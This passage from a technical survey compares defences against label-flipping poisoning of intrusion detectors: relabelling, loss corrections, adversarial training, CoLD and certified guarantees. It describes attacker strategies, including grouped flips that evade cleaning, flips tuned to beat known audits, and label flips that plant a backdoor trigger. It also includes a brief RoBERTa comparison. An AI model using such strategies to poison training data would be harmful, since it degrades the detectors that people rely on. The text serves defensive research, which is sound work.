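Suppose m attacks of a rare kind lie close together, surrounded by benign traffic. Each has the other m − 1 among its nearest neighbours, so at η = 0.5 cleaning relabels all m as benign once k exceeds 2(m − 1). For the 11 Heartbleed records in CIC-IDS2017, this would happen at k = 21. If an attacker first relabels six of them as benign, k = 10 is enough, because the ten nearest neighbours of each remaining attack then include six records labelled benign and only four labelled as attacks.

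Paudice and colleagues expect wrongful relabelling to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm to the classifier. That is plausible for their data, where the classes were similar in size, but it does not hold for the earlier detector with one feature and 1,000 attacks among 10,000 flows. There, attacks outnumber benign flows only above x = 2.10, so with a large k the rule labels every flow above that point "attack" and every flow below it "benign". Even if every original label is correct, the rule mislabels 539 of the 1,000 attacks and 161 of the 9,000 benign flows.

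A linear rule trained on the result still puts its boundary at 2.10, so the default operating point does not change. But an operator who wants an alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 10% can no longer use the labels to find the threshold for it.

Relabelling also doesn't undo the threshold shift caused by flipping 300 random attacks to "benign". It makes labels match the recorded majority on each side of x = 2.56, so the detector still catches only 29% of attacks.

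### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects the labels to be cleaned can flip them in groups, so that false labels agree with their neighbours. Paudice and colleagues leave such colluding flips to future work, but in the earlier example with four kinds of flow, they turned the boundary by 53 degrees. The attacker flipped 20% of all labels, made up of 40% of the attacks at (1, −1) and 40% of the benign flows at (−1, 1).

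Suppose that two programs produce each kind of flow in equal numbers, and that their flows differ just enough that every flow's nearest neighbours come from the same program as the flow itself. The attacker can spread the flips across both programs or concentrate them on one, flipping the labels of 80% of that program's flows.

| Placement of the flips | Turn before cleaning | False labels after cleaning | Turn after cleaning |
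|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over both programs | 53° | 0% | 0° |
| All on one program of each kind | 53° | 25% | 72° |

With enough neighbours, cleaning corrects all the scattered flips. When the flips are concentrated on targeted programs, cleaning also flips those programs' remaining correct labels, which raises the share of false labels from 20% to 25%. To concentrate the flips, the attacker only has to guess which flows resemble each other and doesn't need access to the classifier.

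Dey and Islam measured what happens when an attacker has the defender's scoring code. They worked with images and a neural network, and the flipped labels planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer. One audit compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, and another compared each image with the average image features of its class. The class-average audit generally protected better against attackers who ignored the audits. When an attacker targeted the class-average audit, it found only 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour audit found 58.5% of the same flips.

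The neighbour audit was also harder to evade than the comparison with class averages. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find only 5 flips that the audit would miss, against 579 for the comparison. This supports the best reply to the objection about adaptive attackers, that a defence can help by forcing them into less harmful choices. An isolated flip escapes the neighbour rule only where the false label is already common, usually near the boundary. In the 2012 experiments on linear SVMs, flipping the records nearest the boundary was the least harmful strategy. The reply does not cover attackers who flip whole groups of flows far from the boundary.

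Linear detectors avoid one problem that Dey and Islam found. When the neighbour audit used features that the network had learned from the poisoned labels, it was hardly better than chance at telling flipped labels from correct ones, with an AUC of 0.546. With features from a public model trained without those labels, the AUC was 0.967. Packet counts and durations don't depend on the labels either, so flipping a label doesn't change the features used to check it. This advantage shrinks if the engineer uses the suspect labels to select or weight features before the audit.

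### Spreading influence over more records

Relabelling requires a decision about each record. The kernel correction that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in 2011 instead keeps every label and limits how far the SVM can rely on any one of them. An SVM can be trained on a matrix with the entries yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the kernel K measures the similarity of two records and, for a linear SVM, equals xᵢ·xⱼ. If each label flips independently with probability μ, the product of two different labels keeps on average

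(1 − 2μ)² = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ)

of its value. The entries off the diagonal therefore shrink by this factor, while those on the diagonal stay the same because yᵢ² is always 1. At an assumed flip rate of 5% the factor is 0.81, at 20% it is 0.36, and at 50% it is zero.

Suppose an SVM with a single feature, no offset and a high C is trained on two attacks, at x = 1 and x = 2. An ordinary SVM sets the weight to 1 because of the attack at x = 1. The other attack scores 2, so it has no loss and doesn't affect the weight. With μ = 20%, the correction reduces the similarity between the two attacks from 2 to 0.72. Their influences become 0.94 and 0.08, so both now help determine the boundary. Weerasinghe and colleagues likewise describe the correction as making each record more likely to become a support vector, one of the records that determine the boundary.

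Biggio and colleagues found that the correction helped mainly at high C. At low C, the limit on each record's influence already spreads influence widely across the records, so the correction adds little. They also could not choose μ by cross-validation, because the held-back training records used to test each setting have flipped labels too, and settings that reproduce the flips score better. An operator has to set μ by judgement, and a value that is too high weakens the information in correct labels.

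The correction assumes that labels are flipped independently at one rate. Attackers don't flip labels this way, but the correction can still help because it reduces the SVM's dependence on a few records. It helps less against a large group of flips that all push the boundary the same way, because spreading influence among them doesn't remove their combined effect.

Weerasinghe and colleagues reduce the influence of suspicious records only. They estimate how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from each record, a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality, and compare it with the values typical of untouched and of poisoned records. The less a record resembles the untouched ones, the lower the limit on its influence. They report that this reduced error by about 10% on average across flipping and feature-changing attacks. A record of a real but unusual intrusion may also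 lose influence. They cite a warning by Steinhardt and colleagues that when any filter is fitted to suspect data, an attacker who poisons the filter can get past it and do more damage.

### Correcting the loss for an assumed flip rate

For random flips, a defender can do without judging individual records at all. Natarajan and colleagues replace the loss with one whose average over the flips equals the clean loss. With flip rates ρ₊ for attacks and ρ₋ for benign flows, the corrected loss for a record with score s and recorded label y is

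[(1 − ρ₋ᵧ)·ℓ(s, y) − ρᵧ·ℓ(s, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where ρᵧ is the flip rate of class y and ρ₋ᵧ that of the other class. For logistic loss this simplifies to

ℓ(s, y) − ρᵧ·y·s / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

the usual loss minus a term proportional to the score.

A real attack with a score of 4 has a logistic loss of 0.018 when it is labeled correctly. For the signature tool that misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows, the corrected loss is −0.995 if the tool labels this attack correctly and 4.069 if it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × (−0.995) + 0.2 × 4.069 = 0.018, the same as with clean labels.

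With the right rates and enough data, logistic regression trained this way learns the same rule as it would from clean labels. It recovers the threshold of 2.10 in the one-feature example, which neighbour relabelling could not, and the correct rule for Long and Servedio's four examples. Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic data set with 40% of labels corrupted. They also proved that two existing methods, SVMs and logistic regression with different weights for the two recorded classes, can tolerate such noise.

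Correcting the loss requires knowing the flip rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls a bottleneck in practice because estimating them takes clean labels, several labels per record or further assumptions. The paper sets out to remove this requirement. A wrong rate can also destabilise training. If the defender assumes a rate of 10% for both classes, but only 9% of the labels in a group of blatant attacks are false, the corrected loss for that group keeps falling as its scores grow. The weights then grow without limit unless a penalty restrains them.

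*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates the rates from the lowest estimated probability of each recorded label, much as Menon and colleagues do. It then multiplies each record's ordinary loss by

(p − ρ₋ᵧ) / ((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·p),

where p is the estimated probability of the recorded label given the features. Among flows that are certainly attacks, the signature tool labels 80% "attack" and 20% "benign". Those labelled "attack" get a weight of (0.8 − 0.01)/(0.79 × 0.8) = 1.25, and those labelled "benign" get a weight of zero. The method thus ignores the false labels among obvious attacks without a separate cleaning step. But because it relies on the lowest of many estimates, a single bad one can spoil the rate.

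No single pair of flip rates describes flips chosen by an attacker. In the attack that turned the boundary by 53 degrees, the overall flip rate was 20% in each class. Least squares with the correction for that rate multiplies the poisoned weights (0.4, 0.2) by 1/0.6, which gives (0.67, 0.33). The clean weights were (0.67, −0.33), so the correction restores their length but leaves the boundary turned by the same 53 degrees. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the formula to rates that vary with the features, but a defender who knew the flip rate of every flow would already know roughly which labels the attacker had flipped.

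### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training drops the assumption of random flips and exposes the classifier to chosen ones as it learns. Engineers often use it against changed features. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, present FLORAL as the first version of it designed for label poisoning. FLORAL starts with an SVM, in which every training record i has an influence λᵢ between 0 and C, and repeats these steps:

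1. Rank the records by influence and take the top B.
2. Flip the labels of k of them at random, with k much smaller than B.
3. Adjust the influences by one small step that improves the SVM's fit to the altered labels.
4. Move the influences back within their limits, and start the next round from the original labels.

Each round flips a different handful of influential labels, so the SVM cannot come to depend on a few of them. Averaged over the random choice of flips, the products of pairs of labels among the top B records are multiplied by 1 − 4k(B − k)/(B(B − 1)). With k = 10 and B = 100, this factor is 0.636, almost exactly what the 2011 kernel correction gives for μ = 10%. FLORAL's training step therefore resembles that correction, applied most strongly to the most influential records and updated as that set changes.

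Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL kept higher accuracy under attack than the defences and models they compared it with, and that the gap held as the attacker's budget grew. They included RoBERTa, a large language model that they trained to classify film reviews, in the comparison. They also tested FLORAL against three attacks that FLORAL does not simulate during training: ALFA, ALFA's boundary-turning variant, and the greedy attack by Paudice and colleagues. They find that the training also neutralises some of the false labels when the original labels are already poisoned, which is the situation an operator would face.

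Their theorem is more limited. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium between the classifier and the simulated attacker, and takes small enough steps, it stays close and converges. This doesn't guarantee that the resulting classifier is accurate under every attack within the budget. That guarantee requires a different kind of method, such as randomised smoothing or partition ensembles.

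FLORAL may train a linear detector against the less dangerous attack. Bal and colleagues train against flips of support vectors because they expect these to do more damage than flips far from the boundary, which they consider easy to spot. In the 2012 experiments on linear SVMs, however, flips far from the boundary did more damage. The tests against ALFA partly address this concern, but the method centres on SVMs with curved boundaries, so its gains may not carry over to a linear detector.

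### Comparing subsets of traffic features

These defences come from general machine learning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues designed one for network traffic, *CoLD*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. They observe that different kinds of traffic often have similar values for many features. Two malware families may have nearly the same distribution of flow durations, for instance, so a false label can teach a detector to rely on features that don't distinguish them. Methods that judge labels by distance also work poorly, because correctly and wrongly labelled flows lie close together.

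CoLD reorders each flow's features so that correlated ones sit together, then splits them into several overlapping subsets, say four. A small neural network, the encoder, learns to summarise each subset without labels. It learns to produce similar summaries for subsets of the same flow, and to reconstruct the whole flow from any one subset, even after some values have been swapped with those of another flow. A clustering model then assigns a class to each summary. CoLD keeps a flow for training only if all its assigned classes match its recorded label.

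Yang and colleagues tested the method on MALTLS-22, which contains benign traffic and 22 types of encrypted malicious traffic, and on a corrected version of CICIDS-2017 with nine classes. Symmetric noise flips labels in both directions between benign and malicious, while asymmetric noise flips them only from malicious to benign. The test labels stayed clean. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1-score across all classes, for asymmetric noise. ACID is an intrusion detector with no special protection against false labels, and Co-Teaching+ trains two networks that select training records for each other.

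| Attack labels changed to "benign" | CICIDS-2017: ACID | CICIDS-2017: Co-Teaching+ | CICIDS-2017: CoLD | MALTLS-22: ACID | MALTLS-22: Co-Teaching+ | MALTLS-22: CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 40% | 89.0 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 69.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 6.3 | 95.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 86.5 |

A detector that labeled every flow benign would score 5.5 on CICIDS-2017 and 2.3 on MALTLS-22, so the two other methods had practically stopped detecting attacks at 60% noise. This is expected when most of the flows in every attack class are labeled benign.

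CoLD's resistance at that level presumably comes from its clustering, since the majority of labels can't explain it. The clustering assumes one cluster per class and can keep a type of attack separate even when most of its labels are wrong. This assumption may hold less well for benign traffic on a working network, which comes in many unrelated kinds. The encoder also helps considerably by itself. With 40% symmetric noise on MALTLS-22, CoLD scored 91.8 with the cleaning step and 85.9 without it, while ACID scored 61.7.

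The final classifier is not linear in the traffic features, because its last layers are linear but act on the encoder's output. In a further test on OpTC, a collection of logs from an enterprise network, Yang and colleagues used XGBoost. In that test, CoLD raised the F1-scores of two existing systems by 5 to 9 points with 40% noise and by 0.2 to 2.3 points with 10%. An engineer could train a linear detector on the records that CoLD keeps, but these experiments do not show how well it would perform.

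Rare attacks are again the main concern. Yang and colleagues removed every class with fewer than 1,000 records from CICIDS-2017, so Heartbleed was not in the test. CoLD also discards a record if even one feature subset disagrees with its label. If an attack differs from benign traffic in only one feature, any subset without that feature may suggest "benign" and cause the record to be discarded. In CoLD's favour, macro-F1 counts every class equally, so losing one of the smaller remaining classes would have shown in the scores. The experiments did not include an attacker who chose flips to fool the clustering, for example by mislabelling flows that already look benign in every subset.

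### The price in detections and false alarms

Most of these studies report accuracies or F1-scores instead of separate true and false positive rates. The exception is an early study by Hu, Liao and Vemuri, *Robust Support Vector Machines for Anomaly Detection in Computer Security*. They used audit logs from a military network simulated in 1998 and counted the system calls (requests to the operating system) that each running program made. The training set had 300 normal processes and 28 intrusive ones. In the noisy version, 16 of the 28 intrusive processes were labeled "normal", which is 5% of all labels but 57% of the attack labels.

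An ordinary SVM adds a penalty for every record on the wrong side of its margin. The robust SVM loosens the margin requirement more for records farther from the centre of their recorded class. An attack mislabelled as normal usually lies far from the centre of the normal records, so the boundary doesn't have to bend around it. Both SVMs used a curved boundary. The test covered 5,285 normal processes from one day and 22 attack sessions.

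| Training labels | Method | Attacks detected at zero FPR | FPR at which all attacks are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Robust SVM | 74.7% | 3% |
| Clean | Ordinary SVM | 50.0% | 14.2% |
| Clean | Nearest neighbours | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Noisy | Robust SVM | 50.0% | 8% |
| Noisy | Ordinary SVM | 54% | almost 100% |

At zero false positives, the ordinary SVM did slightly better than the robust one on noisy labels, but only by one session in 22. The robust SVM did better on the attacks that are hardest to detect. It found them all with about 420 false alarms a day, whereas the ordinary SVM had to flag nearly everything to do the same. False labels still reduced the robust SVM's detections at zero false positives by about a third. These figures are rough because there were so few sessions, and Hu and colleagues do not give detection rates for noisy labels at a 1% false-positive rate, although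 they name 1% as the usual target.

The nearest-neighbour detector never reached 100% on the noisy labels because one test attack exactly matched a training record whose label had been flipped to normal. The detector classified the attack from that record alone, so a single flip was enough to hide it.

### Putting the defences on equal terms

No study compares these defences on the same linear detector, so their results cannot be ranked. A direct comparison would test every defence on the same flows, drawn from several networks, and give each the same few trusted records. It should also include a detector trained only on the trusted records, since a defence that does no better than this detector gains nothing from the suspect data.

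The flips should range from random ones in each direction to ones chosen by an attacker who runs the defender's code to find flips it misses. Dey and Islam found that the audit that worked better against an unaware attacker was the first to fail against one who knew about it. They also found that spotting false labels better did not always produce a safer model. The researchers should therefore retrain the detector after each defence and measure its TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, separately for each type of attack. A run without any flips would show the harm the defence itself does, including which rare attacks it erases.

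A defence would be worth using if, against an attacker who knows about it, the retrained detector caught clearly more attacks than both the undefended detector and the one trained on trusted records. The defence would also have to avoid making the detector miss any rare attack type when no labels were flipped. If neighbour relabelling met these standards when flips were scattered but not when they were grouped, operators would have to limit how many similar records any one source can label. If loss correction repaired only the threshold, an operator with a trusted sample could get the same benefit by setting the threshold on that sample.

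## Proving how many flips a prediction can survive

A detector that withstands every attack its designers try may still fail against one they did not think of. A certificate rules this out up to a stated number of label flips. It proves that no set of flips within that number can change the detector's verdict on a given flow, however much the attacker knows. The operator can compute the certificate even if some of the labels are already false. If it covers ten flips and at most ten labels are false, training on the correct labels would have given the same verdict, because correcting the false labels takes at most ten flips.

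Without a certificate, a failed attack doesn't show whether a different attack could change the prediction. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) therefore sorts the predictions of nearest-neighbour classifiers into certified, falsified (a working attack exists) and unknown. With up to 97 poisoned training records in the HAR data set, its method left 0.8% of the test records unknown, compared with 100% and 28.3% for two earlier methods. Those methods could only certify predictions, so they left every vulnerable one unknown.

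### Counting flips exactly

For ridge regression, a short calculation gives the exact number of flips. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per record, and t the features of the flow that the detector has to judge. The score of that flow is

s = α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹t.

Each training record therefore adds αᵢyᵢ to the score. Flipping the record's label reverses the sign of this contribution, so the score falls by twice the contribution. Suppose a positive score raises an alarm, and six training records contribute the amounts below, which sum to 0.70.

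| Contribution | Score if only this label flips |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | 0.80 |
| −0.10 | 0.90 |

One flip leaves a score of at least 0.10, but flipping the first two labels gives 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.50 = −0.40, so the certificate is exactly one flip. In general, the attacker must flip labels whose contributions add up to more than half the score. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues prove in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (2026) that the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first, since no other set of the same size lowers the score more. Sorting the contributions therefore gives both the certificate and the smallest successful attack.

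The same method applies to the earlier example with four kinds of flow, where flipping 20% of the labels, split evenly between attacks and benign flows, was enough to hide a new attack at (1, −2.5). An even split would have worked with just over 18.75%. For unpenalised least squares with an offset, αᵢ = (1 + xᵢᵀT⁻¹t)/n. The largest contributions to the new attack's score of 1.5 come from the training attacks at (1, −1), at 5/n each. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the flipped labels must together contribute more than 0.75, which requires any attacker to flip more than 15% of all labels.

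### Where labels get into the weights

The calculation requires that the record weights α do not depend on the labels. Ridge regression meets this condition if the engineer fixes the features and the penalty λ in advance. Using the labels to select features breaks it, because a flip can then change which columns X has. In the earlier LASSO example, flipping 1.6% of the labels replaced packet count with byte count, and a certificate computed for the packet rule would not cover that change. The same problem arises if the engineer weights records by their recorded class, tunes λ on the suspect labels or sets the alarm threshold from records labelled "benign".

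An SVM normally breaks the condition too, since training decides from the labels how much influence each record has. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe an earlier exact method, LabelCert, that deals with this by solving a mixed-integer programme, but it copes with only a few hundred training records. They avoid the difficulty by making C very small. If Q is the matrix of similarities between training records and

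C × (largest row sum of |Q|) ≤ 1,

every record has influence C whatever its label, and sorting works again. For a linear SVM without an offset, the result is the mean classifier from the section on tolerance. With 100,000 flows and 20 independent features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, C would have to be no more than a few millionths.

### Voting over random labels

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) found a different way to guarantee a linear classifier's predictions. Randomised smoothing usually adds noise to the input being classified and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, but they added the noise to the training labels. In principle, the method flips each label with probability q, trains a classifier on the resulting labels, and records its prediction for the flow. It repeats this for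 every possible set of noisy labels and takes the majority vote as the final prediction.

A few hostile flips only slightly change the probabilities of the noisy label sets, so they cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning class has a share p of the vote, the verdict survives any r flips with

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

| Label noise q | Flips certified at p = 99% | Flips certified at p = 99.9999% |
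|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 3 |
| 30% | 4 | 18 |
| 45% | 80 | 309 |

More noise lets a given majority certify more flips, but it also makes large majorities harder to reach. To certify 500 flips at q = 30%, the losing share of the vote must be about 10⁻¹⁴⁸, a share too small to confirm by training classifiers on random samples.

Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore calculate a limit on the losing share directly. With least squares, the noisy score is a sum of independent random terms. In the notation of the ridge example, with aᵢ for the contributions of a flow with a positive score, the Chernoff inequality gives

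losing share ≤ the smallest value over u > 0 of ∏ [(1 − q)e^(−uaᵢ) + qe^(uaᵢ)].

A computer finds this minimum quickly without random sampling. The resulting guarantee is certain, whereas earlier uses of smoothing gave guarantees that held only with high probability.

The experiments measured certified accuracy, the share of test records that the classifier gets right and certifies for at least the stated number of flips. The table shows the best result among several noise levels. For comparison, Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier that fits logistic regression to features from a neural network.

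| Data set (training records) | Flips | Share of labels | Certified accuracy | Undefended accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 (13,007) | 100 | 0.8% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 500 | 3.8% | 74.7% | 46.7% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Dogfish (1,800) | 10 | 0.6% | 86.7% | 29.3% |
| Dogfish | 50 | 2.8% | 71.5% | 0% |
| IMDB film reviews (25,000) | 100 | 0.4% | 53.9% | not tested |

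A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on each data set and survive any number of flips, so the IMDB result means little. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks rudimentary, so the undefended classifier may also be weaker than it appears in the table. The attacker in these tests can choose a new set of flips for each test record, which a real attacker could not do with one training set.

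The smoothing formula is loose for a rule as simple as ridge regression. It certifies no flips for the six-record example at any noise level, although one flip is safe. With many records and very little noise, it certifies about half the exact number. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tight bound that certifies roughly twice as many flips for the same majority, but it takes more computation.

The guarantee as they applied it has a gap, because they set λ from a noise estimate that uses the training labels. An attacker's flips can change λ, and therefore the record weights, which the proof treats as fixed. A few flips among thousands probably change λ very little, but a strict guarantee needs a λ chosen without the training labels.

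### Why the general problem is hard

Sorting a list solves the problem for ridge regression, but Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove a different version NP-complete for linear classifiers in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. In their version, the attacker knows that the victim uses some linear rule but not how the victim trains it. The task is to find the fewest label changes after which at least one linear rule fits every label and also gives the target flow the verdict that the attacker wants.

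The proof starts from a known hard problem called vertex cover. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, the task is to choose the fewest points so that every line has a chosen point at one end. For a triangle the answer is two. Gupta and colleagues translate such a drawing into training data:

- Each point i becomes a benign record in which only feature i equals 1.
- Each line from i to j becomes an attack record in which features i and j equal 1, and so does one feature that all the lines share.
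- The target is a flow with only the shared feature, and the attacker wants the verdict "benign".

The first case is a rule without an offset, which scores the target as benign only if the shared feature has a negative weight. The record for a line between points i and j can then score as an attack only if feature i or feature j has a positive weight. But a positive weight on feature i also makes point i's record score as an attack, so the attacker must flip that record's label. The flipped points must therefore cover every line, and flipping a line's label instead doesn't reduce the number of flips. A fast method for finding the fewest flips would also solve vertex cover, for which no fast method is known.

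The published proof sketch does not account for the offset. For the triangle, a rule with all weights equal to 1 and an offset of −2.5 fits the six original labels and classifies the target as benign, so the attacker needs no flips. Adding enough copies of an all-zero record labelled "attack" fixes the construction, because the copies prevent a negative offset.

The hard part of this problem is searching through all linear rules. Ridge regression avoids this search because the labels determine the rule, and the rule's score on the target is a plain sum.

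### What the bounds measure

Since exact answers take too long, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the number of flips needed. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly, and add up the flips. This is valid because any solution for the whole data set also solves every part. For the upper bound, they add enough copies of the target, all with the desired label, to outnumber the training records. They then train a linear classifier and count the original records it misclassifies. Relabelling those records is one way for the attacker to succeed.

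The tests covered 15 data sets, including digits, texts, loans and census records. The last column below shows how often a classifier retrained with the upper bound's label flips classified the target as desired.

| Data set | Training records | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Desired verdict after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
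| SST (text, word features) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The upper and lower bounds are far apart, and the average lower bound was below 1 on 11 of the 15 data sets. The lower bound was still useful for some records. On Census Income, the median was zero, but 5% of the test records had lower bounds above 500 flips. Nearest-neighbour relabelling raised the average upper bound on only two data sets and lowered it on the rest.

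These numbers can be too low or too high for a particular detector. On the digits, about 11 flips made the desired verdict possible for some linear rule, but the retrained classifier was usually not that rule. On SST, a rival method that knew the victim's model needed 67 flips on average, although its flips produced the desired verdict in only 61% of cases. The 1,758 figure is much higher because the altered labels must all fit one linear rule, so the count includes labels that no linear rule fitted in the first place. For the same reason, a high lower bound does not certify a trained detector. If no linear rule fits the clean labels, a single flip may change the detector's verdict even though the lower bound is 100.

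### Splitting the training data

Partition ensembles offer a guarantee for any type of classifier. In Levine and Feizi's method, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on, the defender divides the training records into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. Each flipped label is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

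Suppose 101 classifiers vote on a flow, 81 for "attack" and 20 for "benign". Each changed vote narrows the gap of 61 by two, so the prediction survives 30 flips in the worst case, where one flip is enough to change any vote. If a defender can show that every classifier voting "attack" needs at least five flips to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 155 flips to change the 31 votes that would reverse the prediction, and the certificate rises from 30 to 154.

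Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtain such numbers from the exact method for ridge regression and small-C SVMs and combine them into a certificate for the ensemble. With two classes, the defender only has to add up the flips needed to change the most easily changed votes. With more classes, the attacker can also move votes to a third class, which creates a knapsack problem that Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve in polynomial time.

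With the better certificates, larger ensembles no longer always survived more flips. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, strongly penalised ridge regression survived 219 flips for the median correctly classified image with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On all ten handwritten digits, the figures were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With a weak penalty, the larger ensemble did better on CIFAR-10, probably because a few flips could change each classifier and only a large number of votes provided protection.

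A single classifier often did even better. On CIFAR-10, a small-C SVM trained on all the data kept some useful certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified nothing beyond 500. For the digits 1 and 7, a single ridge classifier still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best ensemble fell to zero.

Most of these results concern infinitely wide neural networks, which are equivalent to ridge regression or an SVM with a particular similarity measure. For a real network, the certificate is only approximate. For a linear detector that uses ordinary ridge regression on traffic features, the theory applies exactly.

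### How much the guarantees are worth

The certified budgets look small, but where attacks are rare, 2% of the labels can include every attack record. A larger training set does not always help. In the earlier example of 20 rare attack flows with their own feature, eleven flips reverse the classification of a similar new flow whether there are ten thousand other records or ten million.

When an exact certificate covers only a few flips, the prediction really is that fragile, because an attack with one more flip exists. Operators can use the certificate to see which verdicts depend on a few labels, and analysts can recheck those labels by hand. Even a small budget can be useful when the attacker's access is limited. If a customer can dismiss at most 50 alarms, a certificate for 100 flips covers everything that customer can do to existing labels. It does not cover new records that the customer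 creates by staging attacks, because these change X. Partition ensembles have a version that also covers added records.

Protection can also reduce accuracy on clean data. For the digits 1 and 7, Rosenfeld and colleagues report 94.5% for a smoothed classifier and 99.1% for the undefended one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive at small C, but they tested this on image features prepared by a neural network. The mean classifier counts correlated features twice, so it may do worse on raw flow records. Ridge regression can be certified without smoothing, so an operator who already uses it with a fixed penalty loses no accuracy.

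A certificate covers one prediction, but an operator needs to know the true and false positive rates. Rosenfeld and colleagues see per-prediction guarantees as a strength, because an average can hide the one case that an attacker targets. Counting certified predictions also gives bounds on the two rates, provided that the threshold is fixed and the test labels are correct. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 test attacks and 700 of those detections are certified for 50 flips, no set of 50 flips can push its true positive rate on these attacks below 70%.

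The same calculation is less useful for false alarms. If 99,900 of 100,000 benign flows pass and 99,000 of those are certified for 50 flips, the FPR is 0.1% before an attack and at most 1% after it, a tenfold increase. To guarantee an FPR near 0.1%, the detector would have to certify almost every benign flow. Both limits are pessimistic because they allow a different set of flips for each flow, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all flows.

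None of these three studies used intrusion data, and no one appears to have published a test of a label-flip certificate on network traffic. The closest result is for a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and measures each new request's distance from the centre. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Kloft and Laskov derived bounds on how far an attacker can mislead such a detector with poisoned traffic, and confirmed on real web requests and exploits that the bounds were tight. Poisoning could succeed when the attacker was unconstrained, but became arbitrarily difficult under suitable external constraints. These bounds don't apply to label flipping, because the attacker they describe adds traffic and changes no labels. The ridge certificate needs only a table of flows and their labels, so researchers could compute it for the public intrusion datasets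 with existing methods.
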